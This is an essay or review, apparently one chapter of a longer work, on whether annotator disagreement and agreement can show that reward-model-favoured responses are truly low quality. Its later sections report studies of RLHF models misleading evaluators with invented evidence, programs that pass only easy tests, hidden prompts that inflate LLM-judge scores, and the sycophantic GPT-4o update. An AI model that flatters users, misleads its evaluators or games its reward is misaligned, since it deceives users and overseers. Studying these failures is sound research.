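When people split 83 to 17 on a pair of responses, two people agree about 72% of the time. If 17% of people always choose the less popular response and the rest never do, everyone gives the same answer when asked twice, so self-agreement is 100%. If everyone instead chooses it 17% of the time, self-agreement is about 72%, the same as agreement between two people, and there are no stable differences to explain. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answer, because remembering it would inflate self-agreement.

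*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports how often people repeat their own choices between paired responses, which is rarely measured. Ten people compared the same responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. That is no higher than the rate at which different people agree in many of the datasets described earlier. The figures come from different pairs, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but they suggest that much of the disagreement between people could come from individuals changing their own choices.

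With 75 comparisons, the margin of error is at least 10 points. The participants could also answer "about the same", so some of the other 32% may be lost preferences rather than reversed ones. "Slightly better" choices were so unstable that the researchers used only "much better" choices when they tested models.

People may answer more consistently when the question is more descriptive. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some pairs again with the order reversed. They gave the same rating for similarity of meaning in 19 of 24 cases, and the average change was about a fifth of a point.

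### Does it matter who the annotator is?

If some disagreement is stable, it may follow the annotators' backgrounds. This is hard to study when each person sees different responses. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset*, avoided the problem by having every annotator judge the chatbot's last reply in the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke it into saying something unsafe. The researchers recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for a balance of age and ethnic groups, and excluded 19 for low-quality work, which left 104 judgments per conversation. Just over 60% of all judgments were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure".

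Agreement within ethnic groups varied, and which group agreed most depended on the statistic. Latine annotators had the highest inter-rater reliability, while white annotators were the most likely to choose their group's most popular answer. Aroyo and colleagues also found that some demographic traits mattered more than others.

They acknowledge that more work is needed to separate sincere beliefs from errors. For example, their quality filter removed people who worked suspiciously fast and people who gave every conversation the same label. Someone who gave the same label every time was probably careless, but might have sincerely thought that none of the replies was unsafe.

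In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) used the same 350 conversations to find out what different groups objected to. They first had a language model check each conversation for a list of features, such as a false claim or a change of subject. They then fitted simple rules that predicted when each group's majority would call a reply unsafe, and looked for rules that applied to one group but not another.

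In one conversation, a user insisted that the Earth was flat and surrounded by a wall of ice. The chatbot responded kindly and changed the subject to Mount Everest. Millennial annotators tended to consider this unsafe, while older ones were more likely to accept it. In another, the chatbot suggested tea for a cough. College-educated annotators labelled this unsafe, and those with a high-school education or less labelled it safe. Oesterling and colleagues don't claim that age or education caused these differences, and they warn against using group patterns to predict individuals' views.

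*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of people and topics. Its 1,500 participants, from 75 countries, had 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. They first described their backgrounds and values, then wrote prompts and rated the replies with a slider. Some prompts could be about anything, and others were about the participants' values or controversial topics.

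The models' ranking changed with the participants' location. One model ranked four places lower among people in the United States than it did overall, another ranked seven places lower in Asia, and a third ranked seven places higher in Africa. Some of this may be chance, because Kirk and colleagues found that rankings from random samples of 100 people also varied considerably. Even the most popular model in the US sample was chosen at most 45% of the time when it appeared with three others, compared with 25% if people had chosen at random.

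Because participants wrote their own prompts, a regional difference could reflect what people asked rather than what they liked. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by balancing the types of conversation and looking for people who had asked the same thing, such as the seven religious and seven irreligious participants who asked whether God exists. People's ratings still differed when their prompts matched. Easily measured features of the replies, such as length, formatting and refusals, explained only 6% of the variation in scores.

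If people have stable individual tastes, a model trained on someone's past ratings should please that person more than a model trained on everyone's. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by bringing back 530 of the PRISM participants two years later. They talked to four models without knowing which was which. They preferred both models trained on PRISM ratings to an ordinary model, but the one adapted to their own ratings did only marginally better than the one trained on pooled ratings.

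This suggests that much of what the models learned was common to many people. It doesn't show that individual tastes are weak, because the original dataset has only about 45 ratings per person, the training method may not have captured what was distinctive about each person's taste, and tastes may have changed in two years.

Some apparent differences between groups may not be real. In MultiPref, two ordinary crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each pair of responses. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) examines the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs, which Jha attributes to whom the researchers hired.

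But two groups of two people can choose opposite winners by chance. Suppose all four people come from the same population, in which any two people agree 71.4% of the time. If 83% of people prefer the same response in every pair, then when both groups are unanimous, they will choose opposite winners 8% of the time. If instead everyone agrees on some pairs and chooses by coin flip on the rest, they will do so 12.5% of the time. MultiPref also allowed ties, so these numbers don't apply to it exactly, but they show that a rate of 9.2% doesn't establish that experts and crowdworkers have different standards.

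### Different values or different readings of a word?

Two people with the same values may still disagree because they understand the question differently. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Suppose someone asks how to cope with losing a job. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean practical may choose a list of steps, and one who takes it to mean supportive may choose a sympathetic reply. Both might still agree about which reply is more practical and which is more supportive.

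Repeating or rewording an item won't reveal that two annotators understand a criterion differently, because both will give the same answers again. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest interviewing annotators about how they understand the criteria and using a statistical check called differential item functioning, which looks for items that work differently in different groups. For example, if two groups give similar scores on most items but differ on those where being practical conflicts with being supportive, they probably understand the criterion differently.

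The DICES conversations show how misunderstandings and unclear instructions can look like differences of opinion. Oesterling and colleagues compared each annotator's rules with those that fitted the experts' labels. Some annotators called a conversation unsafe when the user had said something harmful, even if the chatbot had replied safely. The instructions covered only the reply, so this was a mistake. Other annotators objected when the chatbot changed the subject without refusing or correcting the user. The experts considered such replies safe, but the policy was unclear about whether changing the subject was enough, so these annotators' interpretation was reasonable.

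Oesterling and colleagues recommend better training for annotators who misunderstand the task, clearer wording for unclear policies, and deliberation when people's values differ. They warn that disagreements caused by unclear wording can be hard to tell apart from those caused by different values. For example, if a policy doesn't say whether a response that changes the subject is safe enough, someone has to decide, and people with different values will want different rules.

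A more detailed definition can also lead annotators to agree on the wrong labels. Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, recount how researchers defined television violence in such detail that their annotators agreed closely. Few viewers would accept the resulting labels, which put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category of violence as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

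Kraus and Kroll propose treating disagreement differently depending on the kind of task. If the task is to count how often a name appears in a document, annotators who disagree can't all be right. If it is to identify sexist language, annotators have to draw on their own experience and beliefs, and there may be no single correct label. Classifying images falls in between, because clear guidelines settle most cases but some images are ambiguous. Comparing chatbot responses can involve all three kinds of disagreement, since one response may contain a wrong number, an ambiguous instruction and a joke that only some people find funny.

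### What each cause implies for a candidate exploit

If annotators disagree because some of them missed an error, the remedy is better checking rather than more votes. Suppose a candidate exploit cites a study that doesn't exist, and seven of ten annotators prefer it to an ordinary response because they didn't look the study up. Their votes aren't evidence that the citation is real. A researcher can show them the error and ask again. Those who change their minds had made a mistake, but others may still prefer the response because they think the rest of it makes up for the error. Their disagreement is then about how much the error matters.

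A difference of taste doesn't make a response bad. If annotators are divided between a one-sentence answer about the benefits of exercise and a long formatted one, and both are accurate, the votes show that the long answer suits some readers better than others. The reward model may still be wrong to score the long answer far higher, but its error would be overestimating how many people prefer it. The same applies when two responses answer different reasonable readings of a prompt, but not when a response answers a question that nobody could have meant.

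When people disagree because their values differ, as they often do about refusals, a researcher can call the response bad only by the standards of a particular group or policy, and has to say which. When people disagree because they understand "helpful" differently, the researcher should define the word and collect new judgments before drawing a conclusion.

If an annotator prefers the ordinary response on Monday and the candidate on Thursday, neither vote is evidence of whether the candidate is good or bad. Researchers can find such unstable votes by repeating some comparisons after a few days with the order of the responses reversed. Simply dropping them could mislead, though. If eight of ten annotators change their answers and the other two consistently reject the candidate, reporting a 2–0 vote against it would hide that most annotators had no settled preference.

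## Can annotators agree and still be wrong?

Annotators may agree because they all judged a response correctly or because they all made the same mistake, and no agreement statistic can distinguish these cases. If 83% of annotators prefer one response in every pair and 17% prefer the other, two randomly chosen annotators will agree about 72% of the time, whether the majority chose the better response or the worse one.

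Discarding disputed pairs doesn't ensure that the remaining labels are correct. Suppose that annotators unanimously choose the better response in 50 of 100 pairs, unanimously choose the worse one in 10 because they all miss the same error, and split on the other 40. Dropping the 40 raises agreement to 100%, but unanimous mistakes now make up 17% of the pairs instead of 10%.

### Confident answers

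Changing a response's tone can easily produce hidden errors of this kind. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had language models summarise news articles, write product descriptions and answer how-to questions. Before each request, they inserted an instruction that annotators couldn't see. They told the model either to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to sound cautious and uncertain, to use simple words, as if for a child, or to use complex technical language.

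One group of crowdworkers rated the overall quality of the responses, and another marked specific kinds of error, such as false statements. Changing a response's tone might also affect how many errors it actually contains, so the researchers themselves checked 300 examples for each kind of error.

Crowdworkers found fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap was larger for assertive responses and smaller for cautious ones. Crowdworkers also found more factual errors in cautious responses than in responses written without instructions about tone, whereas the researchers found fewer. Cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be false. A bias that annotators share can therefore lower the rating of a good response as well as raise the rating of a bad one.

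This problem would have been hard to detect from agreement figures. In a companion experiment on the same kinds of task, Hosking and colleagues measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, another statistic that corrects for chance. It ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which they describe as good. But when one label is rare, AC1 can be high even if annotators seldom look for errors. For example, two annotators who tick "no error" at random on 90% of responses have a kappa of 0 but an AC1 of 0.78.

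These crowdworkers did read the responses, since over 97% of the time they gave a lower rating to a decoy that answered a different request. But noticing a decoy takes much less effort than checking a fact. The main weakness of the tone experiment is that the researchers supplied the reference labels for their own hypothesis, which they acknowledge aren't strictly unbiased.

### Persuasive answers

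*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) avoided that weakness by using tasks with an answer key. In one task, taken from the reading-comprehension collection QuALITY, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, taken from the programming collection APPS, it wrote a program.

The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew Python. The readers had three minutes to judge an answer, with the passage in front of them. The students had ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

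Wen and colleagues compared each model before and after RLHF. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted as right, and the error rate is the share of all outputs they misjudged.

| Task and source of the reward | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF | Error rate before RLHF | Error rate after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgments of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
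| Reading, reward model trained on general chatbot preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

After RLHF, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct hardly rose. Evaluators had an error rate of 58.5%, which is worse than the 50% expected from guessing between two answers.

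In the reading task, evaluators accepted invented statistics and quotations. In the programming task, they usually wrote a few simple tests, and wrong programs from the RLHF model could pass all of them. One such program passed only 27% of the official tests. The version from before RLHF passed 58%, but it was more readable and evaluators could easily find its error.

The programming evaluators' judgments also correlated more strongly with one another's (0.63) than with whether the program was correct (0.49). One would expect this if the evaluators all took the same shortcut.

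More votes would make such errors more likely. If each evaluator has a 65.1% chance of accepting a wrong answer, a majority of three will accept it 72% of the time, and a majority of eleven 85% of the time. This assumes that evaluators judge independently and that all wrong answers are equally convincing. Real answers vary in how convincing they are, but if a wrong answer persuades more than half of the people who see it, a larger panel will still be more likely to accept it.

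Researchers dispute whether ordinary RLHF causes this problem. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examine the original code and attribute much of the result to faults in the training set-up. The code cut the passages so short that, in about 86% to 88% of cases, the model couldn't have worked out the answer. The reward models never received the passages, so they could only reward arguments that sounded right.

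Chandna and colleagues repaired these faults for the reading task with the general reward model. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. In the original experiment, it had stayed near 50%. When they put the faults back and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but didn't fall as the reward rose. The original result may have depended on the older model as well as the missing text.

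They didn't repeat the human evaluation. Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people, but evaluators still accepted about two-thirds of the wrong answers to the reading questions. The faulty set-up may even be the more relevant one for candidate exploits, because a search for responses that a reward model overrates also favours responses the model rates as correct, whether or not they are true.

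### Citations and tuned responses

People may also reward signs of reliability without checking them. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) collected votes from users who compared answers from chatbots that search the web. For about 800 conversations, they had a language model check whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it. They then added the counts of supporting and irrelevant citations to a Bradley–Terry model of the votes. The coefficients were 0.285 for supporting citations and 0.273 for irrelevant ones, so both were about equally associated with winning.

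This is only a correlation, and answers with many irrelevant citations may have been better in other ways. But no one would have noticed the problem from the agreement rate. Experts who judged 100 of the comparisons agreed with the users 68% of the time, excluding ties, which is ordinary for chatbot responses.

Researchers judging answers to scientific questions seem to have different tastes from Search Arena's users. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) analysed 12,249 comparisons by 102 researchers. A one-standard-deviation increase in a response's relative number of citations was associated with a 3.5-point lower chance of winning, while the same increase in the diversity of its sources was associated with a 1.8-point higher chance. Expertise may not explain the contrast with Search Arena, because the questions, chatbots and statistical controls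 also differed. Still, a group's consistent preference for citations may reflect who is in the group as much as the quality of the answers.

Responses tuned to score well are also hard to recognise. In *Reverse Engineering Human Preferences with Reinforcement Learning*, Alazraki, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write hidden instructions for a chatbot, rewarding the model when an LLM judge gave the chatbot's responses high scores. One chatbot's average score rose from 7.29 to 7.93 out of 10.

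Sixteen annotators who had relevant expertise and knew about the possible manipulations then tried to identify the altered responses. They flagged 14% of the responses written under the hidden instructions and 12% of the unaltered ones, or about eight and seven responses out of roughly 57 of each kind. Cruder manipulations were easy to spot. When the researchers added a sentence saying that most people would give the response top marks, annotators flagged every case.

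The annotators didn't notice the tuning, but this doesn't mean they overlooked poor quality, because the altered responses were about as good as the originals. Expert raters who didn't know which responses were altered gave an average rating of 6.24 to those written with the hidden instructions and 6.22 to those written without. Final answers to mathematics and reasoning questions were correct 44.2% of the time with the instructions and 45.9% without. The LLM judge overrated the altered responses, perhaps because of their tidier layout.

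### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, is the clearest public example of favourable feedback for behaviour that a developer later called bad. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users too much. OpenAI finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this helped weaken the main reward that had kept sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good in general, but none of those it used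 to approve releases measured sycophancy.

Some of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. They didn't explicitly identify sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update based on these impressions alone. It released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

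OpenAI explained why the update was bad by appealing to standards other than users' votes. One was its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave and explicitly discourages sycophancy. Another was possible harm, since the model had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. An earlier OpenAI post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, described the responses as "overly supportive but disingenuous". In that post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction.

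These standards can conflict. Long-term satisfaction is still a user preference, only measured later, so it would count against flattery only if users eventually tired of being flattered, whereas a rule against sycophancy applies whether or not they do.

The episode is limited evidence that annotators can agree and still be wrong. OpenAI published no figures from the A/B test, so outsiders can't tell how many users preferred the new version or by how much. OpenAI also changed its mind partly because of user feedback it monitored after the release, so the disagreement wasn't simply between users and experts.

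### Advice and emotional support

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments, with 2,405 participants, on what people like in personal advice and how it affects them. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a conflict and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their actions. They did not know that a Reddit community had judged the person in their position to be in the wrong. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that was either sycophantic or not.

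Participants rated the quality of sycophantic replies about 9% to 15% higher. Participants who received these replies also became more convinced they were right, and were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. If good advice should help people recognise their own faults, participants gave higher ratings to the worse advice.

That conclusion depends on what people ought to have done. The experiments had no neutral reply, so part of the difference may come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. In the real conflicts, no outside group had decided who was at fault, and some participants may have been right to stand firm. In the imagined ones, a majority of strangers on Reddit had decided. Outside judges and the people receiving advice had reached different conclusions, and treating the outsiders as correct is a choice of standard.

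*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan and colleagues, 2026) compared the judgments of lay people with those of clinically trained raters. The researchers had GPT-5.6 answer Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice, responding to each post in its default style, as a friend and as a therapist. They separated three behaviours: soothing the writer, offering another way to see the situation, and endorsing the writer's own interpretation or moral judgment. Across almost 9,000 responses, the friend version endorsed the writer's view more and offered fewer new perspectives than the therapist version.

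Two clinically trained raters assessed 60 of the responses, and 94 lay adults assessed a set of 90 that included those 60. The lay majority detected 18 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked (60%, 95% confidence interval 42% to 75%). The lay adults rated the friend and therapist versions about equally helpful, averaging 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4.

Chi and colleagues conclude that ratings of helpfulness can hide differences in what responses do. Their results support this but don't show that lay people preferred bad responses. Endorsement can be appropriate when someone really has been treated unfairly, and the study didn't measure how the responses affected anyone's wellbeing.

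The trained raters aren't a firm reference either. Their weighted kappa for endorsement was only 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The average lay rating matched the average trained rating about as well, at 0.41, although averages contain less random variation than individual ratings. Lay people hardly agreed with one another about endorsement (single-rater ICC of 0.08), so they didn't share a mistaken view of it, and similar helpfulness scores hid the difference.

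### Would better checking solve the problem?

Many of these annotators lacked time, training or an answer key, and better checking would largely have exposed the factual errors they missed. Hosking and colleagues found false statements that crowdworkers had missed. Wen and colleagues gave evaluators three minutes with QuALITY passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which most people would need about 15 minutes to read. The answer key came from three to five people who had no time limit. For the programs, it came from an average of 34 tests per problem, whereas evaluators typically wrote only a few.

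Better checking can also improve training. When Wen and colleagues trained models using the answer key as the reward instead of approximations of human approval, the models' wrong outputs misled people far less often.

But the experiment doesn't show how much checking is enough, because Wen and colleagues didn't vary the evaluators' time or skill. The QuALITY answer key also rests on human agreement, though among people who had more time to read. That is reasonable for questions about a passage, because anyone who doubts the key can go back to the text. Programming tests are open to a similar doubt, since a program can pass all 34 and still fail on an untested input.

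Responses can also be optimised to pass a more thorough check. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing two easy tests, and the resulting programs could pass other simple tests that evaluators wrote later. If someone searches for responses that pass a longer check, the search will select for any errors the check misses.

The reply fails when a response contains no error to find. A flattering answer about a quarrel, for example, may say nothing false. A reader may come to dislike it after an hour's thought, but no passage or test can show that the later opinion is the correct one. Expertise helps only if experts agree about what makes such an answer bad, and Chi and colleagues' trained raters often disagreed even about whether a response endorsed the writer's view. OpenAI could judge its update by a rule it had already written down, but someone who rejected that rule could conclude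 from the same responses and user ratings that the update was an improvement.

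## What could "truly low quality" mean?

Anyone who calls a response low quality is applying a standard, even if they haven't consciously chosen one. The standard might be what most users prefer, how people would judge the response with full information and time, a profession's norms, a written specification, or what someone can check or observe once people act on the response. Or quality might exist only relative to a particular person and purpose.

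These standards can differ on the same response. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, one response to a question about choosing a gold or silver necklace is a 356-word list of factors, and another says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Suppose everything in both responses is true and a reward model scores the long one far higher. Is the long one truly low quality?

### What most users prefer

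If 60% of the users who ask a question prefer a short answer to a long one, the long one is worse by majority preference. Developers can measure this preference directly, without relying on researchers' own taste. But "truly low quality" would be an odd description of an answer that 40% of users prefer. The result also depends on whose preferences are counted, since people reading on a phone may choose differently from paid annotators.

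More seriously, people may prefer a response for reasons that have little to do with whether it is good. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) imagine that most users say they would enjoy a language model that can generate copyrighted short stories. This doesn't show whether those users would think such a model was good once they considered the law and the writers. Similarly, most annotators may approve a response containing a demeaning stereotype because they don't notice it.

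Annotators can also prefer the less correct answer. In an experiment in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), annotators who had the relevant background text compared pairs of answers. They rated the answers equally good in 39 of 96 pairs. In the other 57, they chose the answer with the higher correctness score 41 times, or 72% (95% confidence interval 59% to 82%). A language model assigned the correctness scores, so some of the 16 mismatches may be scoring errors rather than annotators' mistakes.

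### What people would judge with full information and time

A natural remedy is to ask what people would prefer if they knew the facts and had time to think. The classic version of this idea is in *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757), where the philosopher David Hume tried to explain how some judgments of art can be better than others. Hume thought it absurd to rank the minor poet John Ogilby as the equal of John Milton, though he saw the appeal of the view that a feeling of pleasure can't be true or false. His standard was the joint verdict of qualified judges, who have good sense, notice fine detail, have practice with the kind of work in question, have compared many examples and are free of prejudice. He also thought that judges should read a work more than once, because a florid style may please at first and soon become tiresome.

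Qualified judges of the necklace answers would know about jewellery, have read many chatbot responses and have no stake in the result. They might still disagree about length. Hume expected such disagreement and gave the example of one reader who loves conciseness and another who loves a rich, copious style. He called these preferences "innocent and unavoidable" and thought no standard could decide between them. On Hume's view, the long necklace answer isn't bad if qualified judges differ only over its length.

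Hume himself raised the main difficulty, which is how to recognise a qualified judge. He replied that whether someone has good sense or is free of prejudice is a question of fact, open to argument like any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* describes two objections that critics have raised since. The first is that the theory is circular if good works are those that good judges endorse and good judges are those who endorse good works. The second is that identifying judges by Hume's five marks avoids the circle but starts a regress, because someone must judge whether a judge's perceptions are fine enough and whether their comparisons are the right ones.

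The same problem arises when researchers select annotators. To create HREF's qualifying test, for example, they had to decide which responses were better before they had any qualified judges. This is reasonable for easy pairs, but passing a test of easy pairs doesn't show that someone can judge hard ones well.

More information may not lead to a single, final preference either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that preferences also drift or change as people adapt to their circumstances, and a later preference isn't always better informed. Someone who likes numbered lists after a year of using chatbots may have learned to appreciate them or may just have got used to them.

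### What professional norms and written specifications require

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that annotators usually judge how good a response is as a thing of a certain kind, for example by how well it follows instructions, rather than report what they personally want. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues therefore propose that AI systems should meet the norms of their social role, which for a general-purpose chatbot means the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant recognises that some choices are hard, doesn't pretend to know which option is best, and helps the person make an informed choice.

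The long necklace answer fits this ideal fairly well because it gives the user factors to weigh. The short one leaves the choice to the user but gives little help in making it. An annotator who thinks good assistants don't waste people's time could still prefer the short answer. A jeweller's norms would probably concern content more than length. For example, a good jeweller would find out what the recipient already wears and wouldn't misdescribe either metal.

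The weakness of this standard is that people disagree about the norms too. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say definitively what makes a good assistant, and think society will have to decide. Professional bodies write and enforce rules for doctors and lawyers, but not for chatbots that advise on gifts. A researcher who appeals to the ideal of a good assistant is therefore choosing one version of it.

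A written specification, such as OpenAI's rule against sycophancy, makes that choice explicit. But which necklace answer is worse would depend on the specification. A rule against unnecessary length would count against the long one, and a rule requiring answers to cover the main considerations would count against the short one.

A response can also follow a specification perfectly and still be bad. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa et al., 2025) uses prompts with formatting rules that a program can check. In one, the response must summarize how to pay taxes in exactly three paragraphs, with bullet points in one of them and the words "calculate", "file" and "conclusion". A response could satisfy all of these rules and give disastrous tax advice. Adding a rule that responses must be helpful would exclude the bad advice, but annotators would again disagree about what "helpful" means.

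### What someone can check or observe

Checking facts is the firmest of these standards where it applies. The long and short necklace answers both pass if every statement in them is true. But a true answer can still be useless, so passing a fact check doesn't show that a response is good.

Researchers could instead look at what happens when people act on a response. Suppose the user buys a silver necklace after reading the long answer, and the recipient loves it. This is weak evidence that the answer was good, because the recipient might have loved any necklace. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, describe the same problem for legal briefs. A strong brief may fail because of unfavourable facts, and a weak one may succeed because the law clearly favours its side.

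An experiment with many users could average out this kind of luck. A developer could show each answer to thousands of randomly chosen users and compare how many later returned the necklace. But the developer would first have to decide which outcome matters. The long answer might lead to fewer returns and the short one to quicker decisions, and the experiment couldn't determine which of these makes an answer better.

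### Quality for a person and a purpose

Perhaps the question has no answer until someone specifies who is asking and why. Someone in a shop may want the 53-word necklace answer, while someone planning a gift a month ahead may want the 356-word one. Hume also thought that people should judge a work by how well it serves its purpose. By this standard, either answer can be better, depending on the reader.

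But the two readers seem to disagree, and it is hard to explain how both can be right. *Faultless Disagreement* (Kölbel, 2004) defines a faultless disagreement as one in which two people believe opposite claims and neither has made a mistake. A short argument seems to rule this out, though most people think it is possible in matters of taste. Suppose Ann believes that the short answer is better and Ben believes that it isn't. Ben believes something untrue if it is better, and Ann does if it isn't. Believing something untrue is a mistake, so one of them has made a mistake.

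Philosophers have replied to this argument in several ways:

- Realists accept the conclusion and say that Ann or Ben is wrong, even if nobody can find out which. Kölbel objects that the simplest version of this view doesn't explain why people treat a dispute about whether sardines are tasty differently from one about how many people are in a room.
- Indexical relativists say that Ann and Ben are each describing their own preferences. Both can then be right, but they aren't really disagreeing.
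- Kölbel defends a third view, on which a claim can be true from one person's perspective and untrue from another's. Ann makes a mistake only if her belief is untrue from her own perspective.

A researcher can judge a candidate exploit without settling this debate. If Ann and Ben both know the facts and have read carefully, even a realist can't show which of them is wrong, so their votes can't establish that the long answer is low quality. Kölbel also notes that some disputes about taste involve mistakes, as when someone has forgotten what one of two actresses looked like. An annotator who skimmed the long answer could be similarly mistaken.

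Almost any text could suit someone, and even meaningless text might please a person who collects it, so judging quality by purpose could excuse every response. A researcher can avoid this by considering only the purposes that someone who wrote the prompt could plausibly have. By that test, the gibberish that scored well as a story about a girl and her dog is bad, but the long necklace answer isn't. Someone still has to decide which purposes are plausible, and people may disagree about unusual ones.

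### Adding a factual error

Suppose the long answer also says that sterling silver never tarnishes. This is false, and the error matters to someone choosing between gold and silver.

| Standard | Both answers accurate | Long answer says silver never tarnishes |
|---|---|---|
| What most users prefer | Whichever gets more votes | May not change, if few users notice |
| What informed people would judge | Divided over length | The claim is a fault |
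| Professional norms | Depends on which norms apply | The claim breaks any norm of accurate advice |
| Written specification | Depends on the rules | The claim breaks any rule that requires accuracy |
| Fact-checking | Both pass | The long answer fails |
| Person and purpose | Depends on the reader | The claim is a fault for anyone comparing the metals |

Majority preference is the only standard in the table that may miss the error. A researcher could tell users about the error and ask them to vote again, but that would measure informed judgment rather than majority preference.

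Hume retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a cask. One detects a hint of leather, the other a hint of iron, and everyone laughs at them. When the cask is empty, there is an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume thought their palates would have been just as fine if nobody had found the key, but it would have been harder to convince everyone else. Like the key, the false claim about silver makes it easier to convince others, because anyone can look it up, including people who like long answers.

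The standards agree because truth is a criterion in most of them, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. They also agree only that the claim is a fault. Some informed people might still prefer the long answer to one that tells them almost nothing. The case against the long answer would be stronger if it recommended silver on the grounds that silver never tarnishes, because the error would then affect the advice.

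### Why measuring quality partly defines it

Researchers who study tests and surveys would call this a problem of construct validity. A construct is something that can't be measured directly, such as intelligence or helpfulness, and a test has construct validity if its results are good evidence about the construct. A test can be reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results, without having construct validity. For example, a bathroom scale can give the same reading every time and still be a poor measure of health.

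Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, list several ways to examine construct validity. For a test of response quality, a researcher could ask whether the test covers all the important aspects of quality, whether its scores predict how useful responses turn out to be, and whether it avoids measuring something else, such as length. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models and found that 78.2% defined what they were meant to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, meaning that the concept had many possible definitions or no clear one. Only 53.4% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (2025) warns that reliability is much easier to measure than validity, and that researchers can often do no more than argue conceptually that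 their ratings should be valid.

A better definition is hard to find because, as Yang and colleagues point out, each method of evaluating quality is itself a definition of quality. They compared rubrics (written lists of criteria) with overall judgments of which response is better. A researcher who treats rubric scores as the truth will find that rubrics work well.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) shows how much the evaluation method can matter. People rated individual responses from 1 to 7 and separately compared them in pairs. The two methods gave different results for 58% of 500 pairs, including cases where only one method produced a tie. The researchers also trained one reward model on ratings and another on comparisons, both from a language model, and used each to select the best of several responses. When people evaluated the selected responses by comparison,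 those chosen by the comparison-trained model led the original language model by 11.2 points, and those chosen by the rating-trained model led it by 5.3. When people gave ratings instead, the order reversed, with leads of 4 points for the comparison-trained model and 5 for the rating-trained one.

Even the choice of answer options can change the result. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between making people choose one answer and letting them select every answer they consider reasonable. Suppose 100 people judge whether the long necklace answer is too long. Thirty think only "yes" is reasonable, 30 think only "no" is, and 40 think either is. If everyone must choose one, between 30% and 70% could vote "yes", depending on how those 40 choose. A researcher who sees 70% might report a clear majority against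 the answer, although only 30% think it is definitely too long.

Yang and colleagues tried to avoid this circularity by building differences in quality into the responses. They prompted a language model to write legal documents at three levels of quality, then tested whether each evaluation method recovered the intended order. A lawyer with more than 30 years of experience had reviewed several ways of creating the differences and judged this one realistic. The method gives researchers a reference that doesn't depend on rubrics or comparisons, but it still depends on what the prompt writers and the lawyer considered good legal work.

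### Bad, or only worse than another response?

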